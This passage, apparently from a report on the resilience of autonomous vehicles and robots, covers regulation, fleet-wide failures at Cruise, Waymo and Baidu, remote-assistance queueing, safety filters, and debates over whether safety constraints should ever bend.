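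The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement. It does belong to a 1998 agreement that covers a parallel set of rules, called a Global Technical Regulation, but a government still has to put such rules into its own law.

The UN regulation requires a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and must monitor and report performance after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft relies more on these measures and the safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). In June, the drafters were still amending the fallback requirements in the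 final version.

This approach has a clear advantage for resilience. A management system can respond to a new kind of failure that appears in service, whereas a fixed track test could cover only a few failures, and manufacturers would design for those. However, an audit can show that a company investigates its stuck cars without showing that fewer of them get stuck. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

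The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Small delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future, according to an expert report summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The hospital robot works indoors, so neither this regulation nor California's covers it, and the hospital has to set most of the requirements for the robot in the purchase contract.

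### One vehicle or a whole fleet?

Most of these documents cover one vehicle at a time. ISO 26262 applies to faults in a vehicle's systems, and California defines an immobilization as a stop by one vehicle. If a bad update stops 60 cars in the same district, 60 separate reports could all be accurate without including the main problem, which is that an ambulance cannot get through.

An earlier version of California's rules would have treated this as a distinct event. Its list of reportable "disengagements" included cases in which several cars from the same manufacturer obstructed traffic on one road. The California DMV later removed disengagement reporting because it also captured precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. Dropping the routine cases makes sense, but a count of multi-car blockages would be worth keeping.

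Some provisions apply to fleets. The order to leave an emergency area goes to every car, the DMV can limit the number of cars on the road, and the safety case must describe fleet operations and remote assistance. A manufacturer could use its safety case to show what happens when 400 cars request remote assistance at once. UL 4600 and the UN regulation also allow this argument. None of the provisions described here sets a numerical requirement for such an event, such as the share of a fleet that must clear the road within ten minutes of losing the network.

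### Who should be responsible for keeping the service going?

Regulators have good reasons to leave continuity of service to operators. A taxi company loses money whenever its cars stand still, so it already wants them to recover. It also knows its passengers and equipment better than a regulator does. A single minimum level of service would suit few users, because a late taxi is usually an inconvenience, while a late blood sample can harm a patient. A badly designed target could also be dangerous. If a company had to keep 95 per cent of its cars running, it might hesitate to stop them all after discovering a brake fault.

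These reasons are convincing for the passenger's trip but weaker for other road users. The company doesn't pay for the time lost by people stuck behind its vehicle, and customers choosing a taxi on an ordinary day can't see how many assistants would be available during an earthquake. Spare assistants cost money every day and may be needed only once in several years, so a company that pays for them could lose out to one that doesn't.

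Cummings and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore told Cyprus Mail that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman argued that if a company responds poorly to a power cut, regulators should require some proof that it could cope with an earthquake. Linking the requirement to fleet size is sensible because a few tow trucks can clear ten stuck cars, but a thousand can block a city. Neither gave a size, and a statewide threshold could miss a small fleet concentrated in one district.

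A regulator could divide responsibility according to whom a failure affects. The operator would decide whether passengers get another taxi, a refund or an apology. The regulator would require the operator to clear traffic lanes and emergency routes within a set time, even when many cars fail together, and to demonstrate this in a drill with the communications network switched off. The time limit should cover towing as well as driving, so that the operator has no reason to move a car with a serious fault under its own power. A hospital could put the same division into its contract, with a strict limit on how long a robot may block a fire door and a negotiable limit on late deliveries.

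## What have failures in service shown?

Three failures of driverless taxis show how recovery can go wrong on public roads. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian underneath it as it pulled over after a crash. In the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for remote help that many of them blocked the streets. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped on the same evening. Unlike the Cruise failure, the Waymo and Baidu failures each affected a large part of a fleet at once.

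### Cruise: a car that moved again too soon

After a crash involving one of its robotaxis, Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline. A woman was crossing against the signal when a Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no passengers.

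| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode |
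| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. After the impact, it stopped for only a twentieth of a second, then drove toward the roadside to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

A Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, after which pulling over might have been reasonable. Exponent found that the software had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Exponent identified no hardware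 or software failure, so a test that only disabled sensors would probably have missed the problem.

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a check on wheel slip. Her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun, and the car entered a degraded mode that brought it gradually to a stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked without identifying the cause, which supports testing how a machine responds to effects. But it was slow. The wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact, the degraded mode started two seconds later, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

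Remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a short wait for their advice would have been justified. He also speculates, plausibly, that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly.

Cruise's response was also poor. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Staff first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. Cruise reports that the California DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, by the DMV's account, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect could make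 a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The timeline is unusually detailed, but Cruise commissioned the evidence behind it. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers almost none of the dealings between the two companies. Both investigations also excluded safety engineering practices.

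### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some replies came late. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

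The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The authority also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but that is probably a count of stops, not cars. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, or about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, so some cars must have stopped more than once.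 Manual retrievals were only about 4 per cent of that total, so most of the long stops seem to have ended without anyone fetching the car. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency services use when a car is in the way. Emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to city records that Fast Company obtained and the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo summarises in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. The power cut was thus a common-cause failure, because it stopped the cars and also made it harder to reach the people who could have moved them.

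Waymo suspended service that evening. According to GSMinfo, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had asked one of its chief executives to do so after initially failing to reach the company. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that it relied too much on police and firefighters to move its cars. The company said it had changed its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. But it would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

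### How 70 assistants fall behind

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The figure covers all cities and dates from two months after the power cut, so the number available to San Francisco that night may have been quite different.

The following calculation is illustrative. The request rates and handling times are assumptions, because the companies keep the real ones secret. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds:

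capacity = 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute

On an ordinary day, 800 cars that each ask for help once an hour send about 13 requests a minute, less than a tenth of capacity. Now the traffic lights fail, and each car asks every five minutes:

demand = 800 ÷ 5 = 160 requests a minute

The queue grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes.

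This version exaggerates the problem, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If each car drives for five minutes after every answer, the queue levels off. The average stop, including the 30 seconds with an assistant, is then roughly:

minutes stopped = (cars × minutes per request ÷ assistants) − minutes driven between requests

With these numbers, it is (800 × 0.5 ÷ 70) − 5, or about 0.7 minutes. At any moment, about 100 of the 800 cars are standing still. That would annoy other drivers but probably wouldn't block a city. The result changes sharply if conditions get a little worse:

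| Illustrative case | Average stop | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, 30 seconds a request, 5 minutes of driving between requests | 0.7 minutes | 100 |
| The same, but with half the assistants busy in other cities | 6.4 minutes | 450 |
| 70 assistants, 30 seconds a request, 2 minutes of driving between requests | 3.7 minutes | 520 |

Losing half of the 70 assistants saturates the rest, in the way Woods describes, and makes the average stop nine times as long. The same would happen if all 70 were available but each request took a full minute, and unusual situations probably do take longer to assess.

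The formula leaves out some things that would shorten the queue and others that would lengthen it. The load would be lower because cars resolve most of their requests themselves before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. But an answer doesn't help a car that is stuck behind another robotaxi. In the blackout, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also suggests that a badly managed queue could create longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Among the remote assistants, only a team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo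 defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Politicians have paid more attention to where the assistants work. About half of Waymo's are abroad, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticises their slower connection, which takes 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 from US centres. The extra 100 milliseconds could matter when an assistant advises a car in fast-changing traffic, but hardly matters for a queue of 30-second requests.

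Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the illustrative case, if the cars sent requests every ten minutes instead of every five, demand would fall to 80 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. Reducing requests is cheaper than hiring more assistants, and it also helps when the phone network fails, as Axios reports happened during the power cut.

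With fewer human checks, a self-driving car makes more decisions alone, but human confirmation isn't always safer. According to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Such mistakes could become more common if remote assistants hurry through a queue of requests.

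### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides. The police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the cars from behind.

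Help for stranded passengers was slow or never came. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out unaided, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to another passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

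Little has been confirmed about the cause. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" without saying which system, and Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April. In the cars, the on-screen message mentioned a driving system malfunction, while an automated voice told Lu about a "network issue".

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than had a fault in their driving software. Lu's experience fits this view, since his car could still drive to the side once somebody or something responded to the emergency call. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. It names no source for this, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

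If this account is right, Baidu's problem was different from Waymo's. In San Francisco, cars waited because there were too few people to answer all their requests. In Wuhan, the cars would have been following a shared rule to stop when they lost the link. Extra assistants would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars.

Accounts of the recovery also conflict. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, but most evidence points to a long suspension. The same Chinese news site, 凤凰网, reported on 3 August in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that passengers could again order cars in three Wuhan districts, about four months after service had stopped. In the meantime, officials finished drafting a compulsory national standard that requires an automated vehicle to control itself sensibly with its own systems if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance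 fails. Such a vehicle should cope better with a lost link. Work on the standard may have started before the Wuhan failure rather than in response to it.

### The reported halt to new permits

China also stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles after the Wuhan failure, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Its sources, who were not authorised to speak publicly, said the halt prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. They also said regulators had told local governments to review their own arrangements.

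Three ministries did not answer Bloomberg's questions. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report of the suspension. In July, San Vicente (2026) wrote in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorisation was back in force after several months. This makes it more likely that the suspension happened, but it isn't official confirmation.

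The French headline also wrongly implies that all robotaxis were off the road. In April, two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. Existing services elsewhere could therefore continue, but companies that had nothing to do with the failure apparently could not expand.

### Floods and roadworks

Waymo's later failures show that a quick repair can be insufficient. On 8 May 2026, the company issued a recall because its cars could drive into flooded roads, and it updated the software of all 3,791 vehicles. Less than two weeks later, an empty Waymo car got stuck in standing water in Atlanta, according to The Next Web. Waymo then suspended service in five cities. Waymo can update every car almost at once, which is an advantage over human drivers, but an inadequate update leaves the same weakness in every car.

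Waymo also took its cars off freeways that month to improve how they handled construction zones. A San Francisco passenger had said that one drove through an active work zone (SFist, 2026). The cars later returned to freeways, but in November the California DMV banned them from the state's freeways because they had again entered work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV called the problem an imminent hazard. Waymo responded by withdrawing from freeways in all its markets. It described its restriction as temporary, according to *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026).

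A day after the ban, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It was better prepared than for the December power cut, although the two aren't directly comparable because forecasters can predict a storm. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests that the flooding problem may be harder to solve than it looks, and three episodes in about seven months support this.

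### Safety records and the missing recovery rate

Operators respond to criticism of such failures by citing their crash records. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). Both figures come from the companies themselves, but Waymo's is at least based on a large amount of driving.

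These records can be accurate and still show little about resilience. Nobody was hurt when the cars stopped in Wuhan, so a count of injuries would leave out the event. Crash statistics also leave out delayed ambulances, even if the delay harms the patient. Only a tiny share of the 270 million miles was driven during city-wide power cuts, so a fleet could handle every power cut badly without much effect on its average. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's administration now believes robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and that it uses digital boundaries to keep them away from large events.

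Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they mostly record the occasions when recovery failed. A recovery rate needs both a count of recoveries and a count of disturbances:

recovery rate = successful recoveries ÷ all disturbances

Ten reports of stuck cars could come from 20 disturbances, which would mean a recovery rate of 50 per cent, or from 20,000, which would mean 99.95 per cent. The Cruise crash does not show how often the same software had pulled over correctly after a minor collision. Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, but it is unclear whether those not reported stuck recovered by themselves, never lost their connection, or were parked.

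The San Francisco power cut comes closest to providing a rate, because Waymo published a count of successes. Suppose its cars crossed exactly 7,000 dark signals and made 1,600 long stops. If every long stop was at a different dark signal that the car later crossed, 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings (77 per cent) went smoothly. If all the stops were elsewhere, such as in the traffic jams, every crossing went smoothly. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, and stops of less than two minutes are not counted.

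To narrow the range, Waymo would have to publish where each car stopped, for how long, and whether it started moving again on its own, with remote advice or with physical help. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose even how often their cars receive remote help.

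## When do strict safety constraints prevent recovery, and which should give way?

A rule to stop when in doubt would have prevented the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian after its crash in San Francisco, but the same rule leaves cars in traffic lanes, where stalled Waymo and Baidu cars have got in other people's way. Engineers therefore have to decide which safety constraints a machine may break to recover, how far, and for how long. Many apparent conflicts between safety and recovery come from a badly set threshold or a missing rule, so engineers face this choice less often than it seems.

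### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* is software that checks each command before the machine carries it out, and alters or blocks any command that would take the machine out of a set of safe states. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter works independently of the controller that proposes the commands. Engineers can therefore put the same filter behind a learned planner or a person with a joystick.

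Like the decision module in a Simplex design, the filter has to look ahead. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that an action that breaks no constraint can still make a catastrophe unavoidable. The filter therefore needs a smaller set than all the states that satisfy the constraint, containing only those from which the robot can satisfy it indefinitely. Control engineers call such a set *controlled invariant*. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) says the full set is unlikely to be controlled invariant when the machine's commands have limits, as a robot's brakes do.

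Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the smaller set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple version, the filter accepts a command only if:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. For the hospital robot's rule about keeping half a metre from people, h could be the distance minus 0.5 metres. Driving towards a patient at speed v reduces h by v every second, so the condition becomes:

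v ≤ α × (distance − 0.5)

If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when the patient is 3.5 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s when the patient is 1.5 metres away. At 0.5 metres it must stand still. If the planner commands a higher speed than allowed, the filter reduces it to this limit.

### When no command is allowed

Suppose a patient steps out of a doorway 0.3 metres in front of the robot. Then h is −0.2, and the formula requires the robot to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. That is sensible unless another patient is standing 0.4 metres behind the robot. The formula then also requires it to move forwards, and no speed satisfies both conditions. The formula doesn't specify whether the robot should stand still, edge sideways or back up very slowly.

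Weak brakes can cause the same problem. To obey the formula as it approaches a patient at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to decelerate at 0.75 m/s², but on the wet floor it can manage only 0.5 m/s². At 3.5 metres the filter therefore has no valid command. Yet if the robot braked as hard as it could after the usual 0.3-second delay, it would stop about 0.8 metres from the patient.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Filters usually find each command by solving a small optimisation problem, which may have no solution when safety conditions conflict with the actuators' limits. For machines with linear equations of motion, the paper shows how to work out the region where a solution exists. An engineer could use this to find some conflicts before the robot goes into service.

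A disturbance can still push the robot out of that region. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) points out that standard barrier methods assume the machine starts inside the safe set, but it may enter an unsafe area that it had not detected. Strict constraints then conflict with recovery because every available action breaks some constraint, so a rule to obey them all no longer helps the robot choose. Its next action depends on whatever default a programmer wrote for when the filter finds no solution.

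### Too much caution, or someone else's risk

A robot may also fail to recover because its limits are too cautious. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compared two filters on a four-joint excavator and a seven-joint robot arm. One filter always allowed for the worst possible disturbance, while the other estimated the actual disturbance during the movement. Both kept the joints within their limits, but the worst-case filter kept them so far inside that the machines could not use much of their permitted range. An arm restricted this way might be unable to back out of a jam.

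No safety constraint has to give way in that case, because a better estimate restores the arm's range. The safety proof assumes that the estimate's error stays within a bound, but the estimate takes a moment to catch up when a disturbance begins, so it is least trustworthy during a sudden knock.

In other cases, stopping satisfies every constraint in the robot's software but puts somebody else in danger. A hospital robot that waits across a fire door keeps half a metre from everyone but could still trap them in a fire. The remedy is to add a constraint against blocking fire doors. If the lidar fails while the robot is in the doorway, however, that constraint may conflict with the one against driving without lidar, and engineers then have to compare the risk of blocking the door with the risk of moving.

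### Wait in the lane or creep to the shoulder?

A car with a damaged sensor has stopped in a live traffic lane. It can wait for help, or creep to the hard shoulder with the sensors it has left. Let p be the probability that it hits something on the way, r the risk per minute that another vehicle hits it while it stands in the lane, and T the number of minutes until help arrives. For small risks, the total risk of waiting is about r × T, so moving is safer if:

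p < r × T

Suppose, for illustration, that moving the car carries a risk of p = 0.001 and waiting carries a risk of r = 0.0001 per minute. The two risks are equal when the wait is p/r, or 10 minutes. If help takes 60 minutes, waiting carries a risk of 0.006, so the car should move, and a rule never to drive with a damaged sensor would be wrong. If help takes 5 minutes, waiting carries a risk of only 0.0005, so the car should stay where it is, even though this breaks a rule always to clear the lane.

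The car rarely has an exact value for T, the wait for help. If help takes 5 minutes in 80% of cases and an hour in the other 20%, the average wait is 16 minutes, so moving is safer even though help will probably come quickly.

A wrong diagnosis matters more, because it makes p unknown. The Cruise software, for example, mistook its crash for a side impact. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the diagnosis is wrong, and that moving would then cause harm one time in ten:

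p = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

| Illustrative case | Risk of moving | Risk of waiting | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in 5 minutes | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Wait |
| Help in 60 minutes | 0.001 | 0.006 | Move |
| Help in 5 minutes (80%) or 60 minutes (20%) | 0.001 | 0.0016 | Move |
| Help in 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.003 | Move |
| Help in 30 minutes, 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis | 0.006 | 0.003 | Wait |

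A small doubt about the diagnosis raises the break-even time from 10 minutes to about an hour. It also makes it valuable to have a remote assistant check the cameras. Waiting one more minute for that check adds only 0.0001 to the risk, so if help is an hour away, the check is worth making even if it would catch only about 2 per cent of wrong diagnoses.

The formula treats all collisions as equally bad. If a crash at motorway speed does ten times as much harm as a bump at walking pace, the break-even time when the diagnosis is certain falls from 10 minutes to one. But a creeping car could hit a stranded driver on foot. The shoulder is also risky, and if it is a fifth as dangerous as the lane, the original 10-minute break-even time rises to 12.5 minutes.

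Nobody has good values for p after an unusual fault, so a car probably shouldn't calculate the answer each time. Engineers can use the formula in advance to write simpler rules for particular roads, and to find out which assumption, if changed, could reverse those rules.

### When an emergency stop makes a robot fall

Cutting the power is the traditional last resort for an industrial machine. When a fixed robot arm loses power, it stops and brakes hold its joints. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if its power is cut, it may fall on the person who pressed the stop button. When a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall topples, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

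Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound model, 4NE1, to try to recover its balance if a knee joint fails, and to collapse onto itself if it can't. This is the account of the company's founder, David Reger, rather than a test result, but the idea is sensible because the robot needs power for long enough to get down.

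Keeping the power on is dangerous when the fault is in the controller, because it gives the robot more time to hit somebody. Mint also mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child. The right emergency stop therefore depends on whether the joints still follow commands. A simple button can't detect this, so the robot needs an independent way to check.

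A speed limit can stop a balancing robot from regaining its balance. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that they recommend a maximum walking speed of 0.5 m/s near people, and also calls this figure a safety red line. But if somebody bumps into the robot, it may need a quick step to stay upright. If its software applied the limit to every movement, the robot could fall on someone nearby.

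An international safety standard for these machines is still some way off. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. BSI explains why existing standards leave a gap:

- ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively.
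- ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around.
- ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings.

The project was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025), and is now a committee draft under committee review, according to ISO's project page. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the US trade association A3, said the project was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for around May 2028. She called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

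The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a hospital corridor. The delay is consistent with Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, which found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

### The case for limits that never bend

A robot that is allowed to weigh one risk against another needs accurate risk estimates, which it often won't have. This is a strong reason to give it a few constraints it must never break. Engineers can prove that a simple braking program keeps a robot half a metre from a standing person under stated conditions, but they can prove much less about a robot that may come closer when it calculates that this would be better.

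Fixed limits are also easier to audit. An inspector can check from a log whether the robot came within half a metre of somebody, but not whether p was really 0.001, because a car that creeps to the shoulder and hits something may have made the right choice and been unlucky. A manufacturer under pressure to clear traffic lanes could lower its estimate of p until its cars nearly always moved, and an inspector would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

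Leveson (2026) reports in *Safety-III* that doctors and nurses often waive safety controls, such as a pause for checks before a procedure, because the controls slow their work. A robot that cannot waive its limits avoids this drift away from safe practice.

The argument for making constraints absolute is most convincing for those that describe harm directly, such as a maximum force on a person's body. It gets weaker as the number of constraints grows. Engineers can check most situations in which two absolute constraints both apply, but with 40, some pair will eventually conflict in a situation nobody considered, leaving the robot with no permitted action.

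### Woods, Hollnagel and Leveson

Resilience engineers are wary of fixed limits because the real boundary moves. For example, a wet floor invalidated the hospital robot's verified braking rule. Woods says the boundary's location is also uncertain, and that people easily become overconfident about where it is. He has warned since 1987 that automated systems are brittle, and in his plenary lecture he complained that people dismiss the problem because they expect the next advance in AI or control theory to remove it.

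On this view, a system survives a surprise by changing how it works, including its priorities. Woods points to companies that run large internet services and accept small failures, even at busy times, because they learn from them where the limits are and what helps people respond. A robot that always stays far from its limits gives its operators no such practice. The comparison is limited, though, because a small failure of a robot arm may break somebody's wrist, not just delay some customers.

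Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, makes a related argument about people at work. He contrasts Safety-I, which tries to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, with his alternative, Safety-II, which tries to ensure that as many things as possible go right. People constantly adjust what they do, usually with good results. In a passage that Leveson quotes, he says failures "cannot be prevented by eliminating or constraining performance variability", because this would also prevent the good outcomes. For example, a nurse who pushes a stuck robot away from a fire door may be breaking a rule against touching it.

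Hollnagel's argument applies less well to the robot itself. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he accepts that engineers can analyse technical problems and build fairly precise defences against technical failure, and he does not suggest that Safety-I has held back progress. He doubts that the same methods work for people and organisations. A braking program counts as technical, but a learned planner is harder to classify because engineers built it but can't fully analyse it.

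Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the whole contrast. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she argues that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In her later paper, she adds that things going right and things going wrong are not opposites. For example, a chemical plant can meet its daily production target while releasing more toxic chemicals.

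Leveson holds that accidents happen when a system has inadequate control over hazards, and she defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. By this definition, a robot that breaks a safety constraint to keep delivering is not resilient. Her example of a useful constraint is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers out but also let the Germanwings co-pilot lock out the captain and fly into a mountain. She still thinks the lock is right because attacks are the more likely danger, and she notes that crews now have override codes.

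Leveson's position is less rigid than it sounds, as the override code shows. She says designers often allow deviations from safety constraints when necessary or desirable, but control when those deviations are acceptable. She also says that to recover from a hazard, people need a sign that something is wrong, accurate and timely information about the state of the system, and an action that will help. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were well trained, but after the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, they had neither the information nor the means to control the plant.

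Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post, describes the remaining disagreement. Leveson thinks it is dangerous to depend on people to adapt, because it means the designers have not controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers think this dependence is inevitable, because every design is incomplete. Both can be right about the hospital robot. The hospital should not count on a nurse happening to walk past, but it should fit a brake release that a nurse can find and use. Leveson accepts that designers can't provide for everything and that resilience will always have limits. In practice, they must decide how to divide their effort between foreseeing exceptions and helping people deal with the rest.

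### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also decide in advance which constraint gives way to which. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A *rulebook* arranges the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

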